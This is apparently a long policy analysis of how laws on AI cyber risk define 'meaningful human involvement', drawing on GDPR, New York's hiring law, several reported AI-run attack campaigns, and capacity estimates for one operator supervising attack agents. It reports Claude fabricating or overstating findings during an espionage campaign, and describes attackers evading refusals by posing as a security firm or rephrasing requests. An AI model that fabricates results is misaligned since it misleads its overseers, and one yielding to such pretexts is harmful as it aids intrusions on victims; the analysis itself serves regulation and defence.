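The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to ALLAI's analysis of the Code (2025), signatories must work through a series of risk-management steps before major decisions such as releasing a model or starting a large training run. They must pay particular attention to four risks, including cyber offence.

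The Code describes this risk as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance by making it much easier to become an attacker or by greatly increasing the impact attackers can have. It lists automation as one way this could happen, but the description applies whether or not a person approves the steps. B counts if the agents let one operator do damage that used to take a skilled team. A could also count if the advice turned enough amateurs into capable attackers.

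The Code can omit an autonomy condition here partly because it treats loss of control as a separate risk. California's conduct provision has to cover both an AI that attacks on its own initiative and one that a criminal directs to attack, and its wording fits the first case much better. The Code doesn't fully solve the problem, because signatories define their own risk tiers, and OpenAI reintroduced an autonomy condition in its top tier.

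### Article 22 and token human involvement

Data protection lawyers have dealt with similar wording for years. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. This would typically cover a bank that lets software reject loan applications, but the bank might try to escape the restriction by having a clerk sign each rejection.

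The EU data protection regulators' *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018) treat a decision as solely automated if employees routinely apply the software's result without any real influence on it. Human oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The person overseeing the decision needs the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data.

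In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A woman whose loan application had failed wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant couldn't get the information she wanted, because SCHUFA would have no duty under Article 22 and the bank, which would have that duty, wouldn't have the information. A process therefore still counts as automated when a person acts at the end of it, if the outcome was practically settled earlier.

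In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The proposal would make it easier to rely on automated decisions for contracts, even where a human could have decided instead, but would keep the word "solely". Britain replaced Article 22 in its own version of the GDPR through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", a phrase very close to California's. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person).

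### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 leaves employers to judge how much humans are involved in their own hiring decisions. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules narrowed this to tools whose output is the only factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrides conclusions from other factors, including human judgement. An employer whose recruiters treat a score as one consideration among several can conclude that the law doesn't apply.

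For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. These counts don't show how many employers broke the law, because some might not use tools the law covers and others might have decided that their recruiters' involvement exempted them. The researchers called this "null compliance" and thought that employers' discretion over whether the law covered them could explain the low numbers.

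Weak enforcement probably contributed. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency responsible for enforcement. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Under SB 53, too, a lack of reports could be hard to interpret. California might receive no report of an AI-run cyberattack because none was large enough, or because a developer decided that the operator's approvals counted as meaningful involvement. A developer that would rather not file a report has some reason to count them.

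### Whether these tests suit an attacker

A court interpreting "meaningful" in SB 53 might borrow from these older rules. It would then ask whether the operator in B could change what the agents did, understood the proposals, had the relevant information and in practice altered any outcomes. None of the rules sets a minimum time, but the time available limits how much a person can take in.

The operator easily meets the test of authority, since the agents stop and wait for the operator. It is less clear that the operator has enough information, because six minutes is only enough time to read a summary written by the agents themselves. Whether the operator has actual influence depends on how many proposals the operator changed.

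Applied strictly, the tests can exclude the attack that probably does more damage. Suppose a novice approves everything without understanding it, while an expert running the same agents steers them away from alarms and picks out the most valuable files. The conduct limb covers the novice's attack because the novice's involvement is a token gesture, but it doesn't cover the expert's because the expert's involvement is meaningful in every respect. The tests come from settings where a competent human protects the person affected, such as a clerk who can correct an unfair refusal, whereas a competent operator in B protects only the thief's interests.

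SB 53 already requires the model to have contributed "materially" to the harm. This weakens one possible defense of the result, that more of the harm is the expert's doing when an expert is involved and a law about AI developers should focus on what the AI adds. When agents do nearly all the work at 30 companies, 15 hours of expert attention hardly makes the agents' contribution immaterial.

The older tests suit loss of control much better than deliberate misuse. Even an operator who uses agents to steal doesn't want them to choose their own targets, so an operator with the authority, information and time to stop them is a real check on that danger. A drafter could keep the tests for loss of control without using them to decide whether deliberate misuse counts.

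The SCHUFA test is the easiest to adapt to misuse because it concerns how strongly the outcome depends on the machine's output and doesn't assume the human is there to protect anyone. If the operator in B nearly always does what the agents propose, their proposals effectively determine the attack, even if the operator could formally refuse them. The test would still miss the expert who often overrules the agents. Applying it also requires a record of what the agents proposed and what the operator changed.

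## How to record what humans did in an AI-run attack

Companies that investigate AI-run attacks usually describe the human role with a phrase such as "minimal involvement" or a percentage. Neither is enough to tell whether an attack resembles case B or case C. A useful record includes how often the agents waited for a person, how long the person spent, how much of the work the AI did and what the person decided.

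### What to write down

1. The number of checkpoints, for each target and for the whole campaign. Case B has five per target and 150 in total.
2. The operator's minutes. Time at checkpoints belongs in a separate entry from time spent preparing the attack or using the results. The operator in B spends 15 hours at checkpoints but may have spent far longer setting up the agents.
3. The AI's share of the work, always with its denominator. "90%" could refer to commands, hours or stages.
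4. The kind of each decision, and whether the operator changed what the agents proposed.

Most of an operator's decisions involve choosing targets, approving escalation (letting the agents move to a riskier stage), repairing errors or deciding how to use the results.

Human repairs are the best evidence of what the model can do, because a model that keeps needing them probably couldn't manage case C. The humans' choice of targets and use of the results are better evidence of the harm, because the same break-in can yield a product manual or a list of government employees.

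The record should also include the number of targets the attackers tried to break into, the number of confirmed break-ins, and the damage. Each entry should show whether it comes from a log, an estimate or the attackers' claims.

### Why the measures can disagree

Suppose the agents in B run for ten hours per target, take 1,000 actions and do what would take a skilled hacker 40 hours. The AI's share then depends on the denominator:

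- By running time, the operator contributes half an hour out of ten and a half, so the AI's share is about 95%.
- By labour replaced, the operator's half hour compares with 40 hours of hacking, which puts the AI at about 99%.
- By actions, five approvals against 1,000 steps gives the AI 99.5%.
- Counting preparation, an operator who spent 100 hours building the system has put in 115 hours against the agents' 300, and the AI's share falls to about 72%.

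All four figures describe the same campaign.

The number of checkpoints can also change without changing the minutes of human work. If the operator reviewed each target once, for half an hour, the number of checkpoints would fall from 150 to 30 while the total time stayed the same. Neither number measures how much skill the decisions took.

### What the operators decided in GTG-1002

The best-documented example is a September 2025 espionage campaign by GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the full report, and a shorter post with the same title adds a few figures.

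The operators first chose the targets and built a framework that split each attack into small tasks and passed them to Claude. They got past Claude's safety training by pretending to work for a security firm that was testing its clients' defences. After that, the work went roughly as follows.

| Stage | What the AI did | What the operators decided | Times in Anthropic's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
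| Survey | Mapped the target's systems and looked for weaknesses | Nothing, once they had set the task | None given |
| Break-in | Developed and tested a way in, then used it after approval | Whether to move from surveying to attacking | AI 1–4 hours, human 2–10 minutes (survey included) |
| Spread through the network | Collected logins and worked out what each one opened | Whether to use the logins, and whether to enter particularly sensitive systems | None given |
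| Theft | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | What to take and keep | AI 2–6 hours, human 5–20 minutes |
| Records | Documented the whole attack | Apparently, to hand access to other teams | None given |

Anthropic's post estimates "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign" but doesn't list them one by one. The choice of target plus the decisions in the middle three rows would make about five. In nearly all of them, a human chooses a target or approves escalation, and in the last, the human also decides how to use the results.

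The number of human decisions depends on whether "campaign" means the whole operation or the attack on a single target. If it means the whole operation, the operators made about five decisions for 30 targets. But in the full report, operators "began campaigns by inputting a target", and Claude tracked each active campaign separately. That suggests four to six decisions per target, close to the five in case B. The total would still be below B's, since most attacks failed and presumably never reached the later decisions. For example, if five targets had needed six decisions each and the other 25 had needed two each, the total would be 80.

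Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. The victims included major technology companies and government agencies. The attackers took a large amount of private data, but Anthropic does not say how much or report a financial loss.

### Where the 80–90% comes from

According to Anthropic, the AI did about 80 to 90% of "all tactical work" independently. The company inferred this from the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. It doesn't publish the counts behind the estimate or say how it combined them, so outsiders can't recalculate it.

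The pace of the attack is good evidence that no person typed each command. At the attack's peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first reported thousands per second and corrected this the next day.) Claude also took in far more data than it wrote out, which fits a model analysing stolen files better than one explaining things to a person. These signs show who carried out the steps, but there is no obvious way to use them to calculate what percentage of the work the AI did.

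The percentages also have different denominators. The AI's share is of "tactical work" in the body of the full report and of "the campaign" in the post, while the matching human share is 10 to 20% of "total effort". Tactical work presumably excludes choosing targets and building the framework. Suppose the AI did 85 of 100 units of tactical work, and the operators spent another 40 units on preparation. The AI would have done 85% of the tactical work but only 61% of the campaign.

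By contrast, the human share of the time in the table is only about 4 or 5%, well below 10 to 20%. Across the two examples, the AI worked for a total of 3 to 10 hours and a person for 7 to 30 minutes. Preparation or time spent checking Claude's results might explain the difference, or the two examples might be unusual. Anthropic could see only what happened in Claude, so it had to estimate what the operators did elsewhere.

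The operators probably had to do a lot of checking. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have logins that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. Anthropic acknowledges that the operators had to validate every result carefully, and that this remains an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Yet its two timed examples list only reviews and approvals in the human column. Some of those approvals may have been corrections, such as an operator finding that a login was fake and sending the agents back to work. If so, the model was less capable of working alone than the small number of decision points suggests.

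Outside researchers had different reservations. In AI Risk Explorer's *An Inflection Point in AI-Led Cyberattacks*, Jeff Sims of the security company Infoblox called the campaign an advance towards autonomous attacks but said human reasoning still "gated" it at key decisions. Sevan Hayrapet of 0labs thought the impact looked marginal for a well-resourced state group and described the campaign as more of a proof of concept. Neither disputed the 80–90% figure, but it doesn't cover their objections, because an AI can do most of the work even when a person makes the important decisions or the campaign mostly fails.

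### Campaigns of 2026 with little human involvement after launch

In November 2026, Google announced what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran with no human involved at any stage. The case appears in Google's quarterly *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). The attackers' system, which Google named exploit_agent, uses several models to find flaws in common web software and then attacks through those flaws without asking for approval.

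A person still had some part in the attack described in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). A configuration file contained Russian instructions telling the user where to enter the access keys for AI services. Data on the server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites, and a person probably chose that focus. Otto doesn't give the number of victims or the amount of damage.

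It is also unclear how much of the attack "fully automated" covers. Google's claim is about automating "vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which ends once the attacker is inside. Investigators found scripts for later stages too, but that doesn't establish that agents ran those stages unattended. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, was more careful in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), describing a system "set up" to get as far as "an attempted break-in without a person steering each step". In the same article, Google's analyst Kelli Vanderlee said the attackers had used AI to gain access to organisations, so at least some attempts apparently succeeded.

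An attack from a few weeks earlier was arguably just as autonomous. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, watched a Chinese-speaking hacker use Cairn, an open-source platform for running AI agents. According to Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story, the hacker described the preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. The agents then tried to break into more than 1,200 websites, mostly online shops in four countries, and succeeded against more than 100 companies. A successful break-in usually took about 23 hours, and the whole campaign cost roughly $5,000 in AI use.

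The damage seems modest so far. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the agents took, if any. The equipment maker Deere had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and the home appliance maker SharkNinja said the hacked site held only product support material.

Forlini (2026) covered the same campaign for Fortune in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, under a summary describing hackers as "AI agent babysitters". The phrase suggests someone who watches over the agents and steps in when needed, as in case B, but the hacker in Forlini's main example had no more work to do after launch, which is much closer to case C. In Forlini's other example, an AI model attacked OpenCode, an AI coding platform, for 48 hours and got into the accounts of 1.4% of users, some of whom lost as much as $1,700. Forlini's account doesn't show whether anyone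 guided the model during those two days.

In October 2026, attackers used CyberStrikeAI, a security-testing tool, to divide a whole attack among 44 agents, from the first survey to the final report, but no harm has been confirmed. According to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026), at least 19 organisations, 16 of them in Japan, "were subjected to validation activity". This seems to mean that the agents tested whether weaknesses were real, which falls short of a confirmed break-in. The number of agents also doesn't show how much humans did, since one operator could approve every step the 44 agents take, or none.

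An attack can cause real losses even when humans do little after launching it. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes an earlier case from Google in which an attacker gave a coding chatbot a simple prompt and a set of prepared instructions, and within six hours had compromised thousands of login credentials. Somebody had to write those instructions, which served as a playbook for the agents, and a record that began with the prompt would leave out that work.

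### Campaigns in which people did more

The security firm TrendAI, which analysed the CyberStrikeAI attack, also examined two others against Japan. In one, a person led the attack and used AI to plan and to build tools. Over 24 days, the attacker broke into a map-data server and other targets, and stole land and commercial records, passwords and emails. In the other, an experienced operator used AI only to develop tools and scripts, and ran at least six campaigns between January and October. According to The Hacker News, the confirmed theft came from the human-led attack, not the one with 44 agents.

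Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, provides the most direct comparison because it describes the same attacker working in two ways. In May 2026, this person, based in Zhuhai, China, gave a task to an agent running on the DeepSeek model, and investigators recovered no further instructions. The agent first tried a program with a known flaw. It found 84 copies online and identified one as vulnerable, but its attacks failed because of that system's settings. It then chose a more promising program by itself, sampled about 100 of the 25,209 Chinese systems running it, and found three with outdated versions, but broke into none of them.

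The same person, working by hand, took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. The manual and agent-run attacks together had more than 460 targets. The investigators found the operation because the agent accidentally put the contents of the attacker's home directory online.

This comparison favours the human, but by less than it seems. The agent and the person exploited different flaws in different targets, and Unit 42 thinks the agent would have succeeded against systems with weaker settings. The investigators also recovered only one agent session, whereas the manual work included several days of attacks on a Malaysian government body.

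In another set of cases, people carried out a conventional break-in through a flawed web application, then handed control to an AI agent. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, tracked such campaigns for Unit 42. Faisal (2026), in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed*, reports more than ten between July and September. One agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes, an average of one every ten and a half seconds.

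These cases also suggest that the timing of commands can help show who was in control when no record of the decisions survives. Unit 42 measured a median gap of 23.9 seconds between commands while a human was in control. Long stretches at a much faster pace suggest an agent, though an average gap isn't strictly comparable with that median. A slow stretch could also be an agent waiting for approval.

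Unit 42 investigated a separate group of 25 operations that used Cairn. Human operators ran them, according to EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026), although the headline of Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) calls the AI autonomous. The operations targeted at least 19 organisations, and the attackers gained access to or retrieved data from ten of them. The lone Cairn user had a far lower success rate, about 100 out of 1,200, against targets that were probably less valuable.

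Humans did even more in an extortion campaign against seven organisations by Russian-speaking hackers who used Cursor, an AI coding tool. Many of the agent's commands failed, and the hackers rewrote their instructions until some worked. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* quotes an estimate that AI made them "30, 40, 50 percent faster". That gain is small compared with case B because the hackers had to keep rewriting their instructions.

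Safeguards can also create work for the operator. In a campaign against at least 14 companies, the attacker got around refusals from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex by rephrasing the requests, according to ExtraHop's *AI cyberattacks in 2026*. Rephrasing a refused request deserves to be recorded separately from repairing the model's errors, since the model may have been able to do the work.

| Campaign | Human role | Victims | Reported damage |
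|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Chose targets, approved the main stages, checked results | A "handful" of about 30 targets | Private data stolen, amount unknown |
| exploit_agent | Set up the system and probably chose the type of target | Number unknown | Unknown |
| Cairn, online shops | Gave short instructions at launch | More than 100 companies | Data theft not established |
| OpenCode | Launched the attack; later role unclear | 1.4% of users | Up to $1,700 per user |
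| CyberStrikeAI | Unclear | At least 19 organisations tested | None confirmed |
| Japan, human-led | Led the attack and used AI to plan and build tools | Number unknown | Records, passwords and emails stolen |
| Zhuhai attacker, with agent | Gave one known instruction | None | None |
| Zhuhai attacker, by hand | Did the work | Three organisations and 11 other systems | Data stolen from the three organisations |
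| Cairn, chips and defence | Ran 25 operations | Ten of at least 19 organisations | Unauthorised access or data retrieval |
| Cursor | Kept correcting the agent | Seven organisations | Break-ins for extortion, losses unknown |

### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

A larger set of cases might separate the effect of human involvement from that of other factors. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and records 13,873 observations.

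Anthropic also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, called ARiES, which adds up the threat the person poses, the model's contribution to the harm and the actual or potential impact. Many risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero on one makes the whole risk zero. Anthropic added them because it wanted to notice someone who had built working malware with Claude even if there was no known victim. A high score therefore doesn't mean that anyone suffered harm.

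Technical skill was a weak guide to risk. After Guru and colleagues removed skill from the risk score, the correlation between skill and the rest of the score was only 0.28. The number of methods an attacker used had a correlation of 0.27 with the score. Either factor alone would account for less than a tenth of the variation. Whether someone used Claude through a chat window or as a coding agent also made little difference.

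The more dangerous accounts used AI for hands-on work inside a victim's network. Only 54 of the 832 used it to move from one system to another, and they scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Most of the others were preparing attacks, and 69% had Claude help them develop tools such as malware. A typical account was probably closer to invented case A than to case B.

Moving through a network has one of the highest weights in the scoring, so the link between hands-on work and risk may partly reflect that choice of weights.

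GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100. It used 30 methods, more than the median of 16, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many and several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration set GTG-1002 apart. The group had built a system that let Claude link the stages of an attack and decide what to do next. The researchers expect orchestration to distinguish the most dangerous attackers once hands-on use of AI becomes ordinary.

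That is plausible, but it rests mostly on one case. ATT&CK has no categories for autonomous orchestration, so the researchers couldn't count it across the 832 accounts as they did other methods. The published results also don't include checkpoints or operator minutes. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of the year. Better detection may have contributed to that rise, and it doesn't show that people were doing less.

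### How security companies find and describe cases

Nearly all this evidence comes from companies that sell AI or protection from attacks. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) announced the exploit_agent findings alongside a Google security product that uses its Gemini models. Unit 42 followed its account of the Zhuhai attacker with a list of Palo Alto Networks products. Their commercial interest gives these companies a motive to pick striking cases and to prefer the word "autonomous" when the human role is uncertain, though it is no reason to think they invented anything.

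The cases also overrepresent careless attackers. The Zhuhai attacker's agent exposed its own files, Fagerland searched the web for Cairn installations that their users had left open, and TrendAI worked from three exposed servers. People who leave their servers open may also supervise their agents less than most, so these reports may understate how much humans usually do. Of the accounts that Anthropic had banned, Guru and colleagues selected only ones with enough detail to classify.

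Server records show what the agents did more fully than what the operator did. They contain every command, but not the time the operator spent reading the results or discussing them with a colleague. They also include the agents' own claims of success. Given how often Claude made things up in GTG-1002, investigators shouldn't treat a break-in as confirmed until there is evidence from the victim. In the Cairn case, Reuters asked the listed companies, and several acknowledged an incident, but most didn't reply.

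### Did less human involvement go with more harm?

Campaigns with less human involvement seem to have had more targets, but they did not clearly cause more harm. The agents that attacked online shops got into more than 100 companies with almost no guidance, far more than any human-led campaign in the table. The clearest thefts of valuable data mostly came from campaigns in which people chose the targets carefully or did much of the work themselves.

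There are exceptions besides the thousands of credentials in Google's earlier case. Claims Journal mentions a campaign in which AI agents broke into 25 companies and stole at least 600,000 credit card records, but it gives no detail on what people did. In July 2026, agents took more than 2,564 personnel records from the Taiwanese government in four days, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*. One suspected operator was behind that attack, and it's not clear how closely they directed the agents.

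Even a clear link between human involvement and serious harm would be hard to interpret, because attackers decide how much attention each target deserves. The Zhuhai attacker ran an agent against Chinese systems almost indiscriminately but spent days attacking the Malaysian government by hand. Such choices would produce the link even if the agent could have done the same damage alone.

Target choice probably explains more of the harm per victim. A support site for vacuum cleaners has little worth stealing, however skilfully the agents break in. Orchestration probably explains much of the reach, since it lets agents carry an attack across many stages and targets with few interruptions. But orchestration isn't enough by itself, since CyberStrikeAI's 44 agents produced no confirmed damage.

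The most important human work in GTG-1002 may have been choosing the 30 targets and building the framework. The operators did both before the agents reached their first checkpoint, so a record that starts at that checkpoint would leave out this work.

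## How to calculate the scale one operator can reach

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, seems to limit one operator's gain from AI agents to between five and ten times, while counting the operator's minutes in case B gives a gain of 200 times. Both calculations are correct, but they measure the human share against different totals.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl (1967) doubted that engineers could make computers much faster by running many processors in parallel. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were housekeeping, which had to run in sequence. Even if engineers cut this share by half or slightly more, extra processors could speed up the whole job only five to seven times.

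*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) gives the usual formula for the speedup from adding processors. If a fraction s of the work must happen in sequence and N processors share the rest, the job runs 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N) times as fast as on one processor. The speedup can't exceed 1/s, however large N becomes.

In a campaign, the human work takes the place of the sequential part. If people must still do a fraction h of the work they would have done without AI, output per human hour can rise by at most a factor of 1/h, which is ten if h is 10% and five if h is 20%. The actual gain is lower if people also spend time checking the agents' results.

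Anthropic reported a human share of 10 to 20% for GTG-1002, but that doesn't by itself show that AI let the group do five to ten times as much. In *The Orchestration Tax is You*, Osmani applies Amdahl's law to software developers who run many coding agents, and calls the human the slow, serial component of the system.

### Counting the operator's minutes

The calculation for case B rests on four assumptions, all invented:

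- Each target takes the usual five checkpoints of six minutes.
- The operator works a full eight-hour day and always has a proposal waiting.
- A skilled hacker without AI would need 100 hours per target. (Earlier examples used 40 hours, and 100 would suit better-defended companies.)
- Setting up the agents takes no time.

The operator then handles 16 targets a day. Without AI, the whole campaign would take 3,000 hours of skilled work, or 200 times the operator's 15 hours.

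The last assumption is the least realistic. With the 100 hours of preparation from an earlier example, the saving would be only 26-fold. But the operator builds the system only once, so the saving grows with the number of targets. For 1,000 targets, the operator would spend 600 hours on work that would otherwise take 100,000, a 167-fold saving.

Gustafson raised a similar objection to Amdahl's law. At Sandia National Laboratories, three physics programs ran more than 1,000 times as fast on 1,024 processors, although 0.4 to 0.8% of the work was sequential. For those shares, Amdahl's formula predicts a speedup of roughly 110 to 200 times. Gustafson argued that people use bigger machines to solve bigger problems, and that the sequential part hardly grows with the problem. Set-up time also hardly grows with the size of a campaign, but approval time does, because every new target in B adds another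 half hour.

### Why the two answers differ

The fraction in Amdahl's law is a share of the original work. In B, the operator's half hour is 0.5% of the original 100 hours, so the ceiling is 1/0.005, or 200 times, which matches the count of minutes. The ceiling would be five to ten times only if the operator spent 10 to 20 hours on each target.

The same half hour is a larger share of the campaign's running time than of the 100 hours a hacker would need. Suppose the agents work for two hours before each checkpoint, so that each target takes ten hours of their time and half an hour of the operator's. The operator's share is then 0.5/10.5, or 4.8%. Putting 4.8% into 1/h gives 21, which is the number of targets one operator can keep going at once, not the labour saved. The labour saved also depends on speed. The agents and operator finish in 10.5 hours what would take a hacker 100, which is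 about 9.5 times as fast, and 21 × 9.5 is about 200.

Computer scientists have had the same trouble with percentages. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* points out that Gustafson defined the serial share as a fraction of the parallel computer's running time, so his figure differs from Amdahl's for the same program.

It isn't clear what total Anthropic's 10 to 20% refers to. If it is a share of running time, and the agents were as fast as those in B, the group would have cut its labour by a factor of about 48 to 95. If it is a share of the work people would have done without AI, the factor would be at most five to ten. A drafter estimating a campaign's scale should therefore ask for the human hours per target and an estimate of the hours needed without AI.

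### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can manage "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from how long a robot can run unattended and how long it then needs a person's attention:

fan-out = (unattended time + attention time) / attention time

With 120 minutes unattended and six minutes of attention, fan-out is 126/6, or 21.

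Anthropic's two timed examples from GTG-1002 suggest this is a reasonable guess. Each gives a range of hours for the AI and a range of minutes for the operators. Pairing the shortest AI time with the shortest operator time, and the longest with the longest, gives fan-outs between 19 and 31. Pairing the shortest AI time with the longest operator time gives seven in both examples. All these figures are too high if the operators spent further time checking results, as they probably did.

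A high fan-out doesn't necessarily mean a large campaign, because fan-out measures only how many agents an operator can keep busy. The number of targets per day depends on how many minutes the operator spends on each. If the agents in B became ten times as fast, they would run for only 12 minutes between checkpoints and fan-out would fall to three. The operator would still handle 16 targets a day, because each would still need half an hour of the operator's time. *Fan-out*, by Olsen and Wood, reports a similar drop in fan-out with simulated robots, where making one type five times as fast cut its fan-out from 4.4 to 1.6.

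### Where the formula overestimates

In Olsen and Wood's experiments, people used up to 18 simulated robots to search mazes. The average number of robots active at once ranged from about one, for fast robots that stopped at every obstacle, to nine, for robots that planned their own way through less cluttered mazes.

The researchers had first measured how long each robot could run with nobody watching, but this overestimated how long people would leave it alone. Users often saw a robot heading for a dead end and redirected it early. They also set nearby goals because they didn't trust it with distant ones. An operator worried about setting off an alarm might interrupt the agents in B for the same reasons.

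Motivation also affected fan-out. Some of the paid students made little effort, and fan-out was much higher once the researchers turned the task into a race with cash prizes. A thief is presumably motivated more like the people in the race.

Attention time also rises with the number of machines. Olsen and Goodrich note that the person has to choose which robot to help next and then work out what it was doing. They think working out what the robot was doing is probably the main limit on fan-out. If the operator in B needed four extra minutes at each checkpoint to remember the target, each target would take 50 minutes. The operator would handle fewer than ten targets a day, and the labour saving would fall from 200-fold to 120-fold. Good notes reduce this extra time. In GTG-1002, Claude kept structured records that let operators resume after a break or hand the work to a colleague.

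In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added waiting time to the formula's denominator. They had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed that they needed help. Including these waits cut the predicted capacity by 36 to 67%. The cut was 36% even in a version where the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Only three people tried each version, so these percentages are rough. Applied to B, they would reduce fan-out from 21 to between 7 and 13.

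Waiting for the operator probably does less harm in a cyberattack than in a drone flight. A neglected drone may fly into air defences, whereas pausing an agent inside a company's network usually only delays the attack, though a defender might find the agent. A queue doesn't reduce the number of targets the operator handles per day, as long as there is always another proposal to read.

Fatigue reduces the scale one operator can reach. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. An operator who kept to that limit would handle about 11 targets a day instead of 16, and case B would take nearly three days instead of two.

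### Evidence from people who supervise AI agents

Software developers already supervise several agents at once. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced users at Microsoft, most of whom ran two to four coding sessions at a time. One delegated small, isolated problems to 20 sessions. In a separate trial with 16 people, a planning and monitoring tool raised the average peak number of simultaneous agents from 2.3 to 3.3 and the number of tasks completed per minute by 63%. It didn't significantly improve people's sense of control over the agents.

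Usage data also support this. *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, by jellyfishresearch, found that 84% of Claude Code users never ran more than two sessions at once during a 30-day period, and 4.7% ran four or more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents in the company's research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in mid-August 2026.

All these averages are far below 21, but they reflect what people choose to do rather than the most they could manage. A developer with three agents may have only three tasks worth delegating. The person with 20 sessions comes closest to the operator in B, because the tasks were separate and needed little coordination.

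OpenAI's data suggest that five checkpoints per target is too few. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. If hacking were similar, 100 hours of work would need at least six to 12 interventions. Twelve interventions of six minutes each would take 72 minutes per target, so the operator would handle six or seven targets a day. Doing the same work by hand would still take more than 80 times as long.

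Better software could reduce the number of interruptions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one human, where every answer delays the other tasks in the queue. It recommends that agents keep working after they ask, withdraw questions they resolve themselves, and let a central system choose which question the person sees next. It also finds that the number of questions is a poor measure of how well agents use human attention, because an agent that can withdraw its questions may ask more of them but take up less attention overall.

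People may also stop reading the proposals properly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation", in which agents produce more than anyone can review and repeated requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex. This is a failure for an honest company, but it speeds up a thief's campaign. An operator who spent one minute per approval could handle 96 targets a day, but would miss errors such as logins that don't work.

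### When operators become the bottleneck

The serious objection to treating B like C is that B can grow only by adding operators, while C can grow by adding computing power. Operators also need pay, and they may get caught or inform on the others. In the attack on more than 1,200 websites described earlier, the AI use cost only about $4 per site, though harder targets would cost more.

Suppose each target takes ten hours of agent time in C, as it does in B. Seven agents running day and night would then match the 16 targets a day that one operator handles in B. A hundred agents would handle 240 a day, for which B would need 15 operators.

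B can reach every target that C can until the attacker wants to reach more targets than the available operators can handle in time. That limit is 16 × operators × working days, so one operator can handle 320 targets in a month of 20 working days and 4,000 in a year of 250.

Full autonomy makes the most difference when the deadline is short, because one operator can then attack far fewer companies. If companies will fix a newly discovered flaw within two days, one operator can attack only 32 of them in that time. A thousand agents working as in C could attack 4,800, and matching them would take 150 operators.

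Some attackers, however, have no use for more capacity. Olsen and Wood use "task saturation" for the point where a task has no useful work for another robot. In B, a spy interested in 30 particular organisations reaches that point within two days.

Whether B can cause severe harm before operators run short depends on the damage per target. The table's benchmarks are the $1 billion in California's and New York's laws and $100 billion, which is below the "hundreds of billions" in OpenAI's framework. The table assumes that the damage to all targets is added together and that every attack succeeds.

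| Operators and time | Targets | Average damage per target to reach $1 billion | Average damage per target to reach $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator, two days | 30 | $33 million | $3.3 billion |
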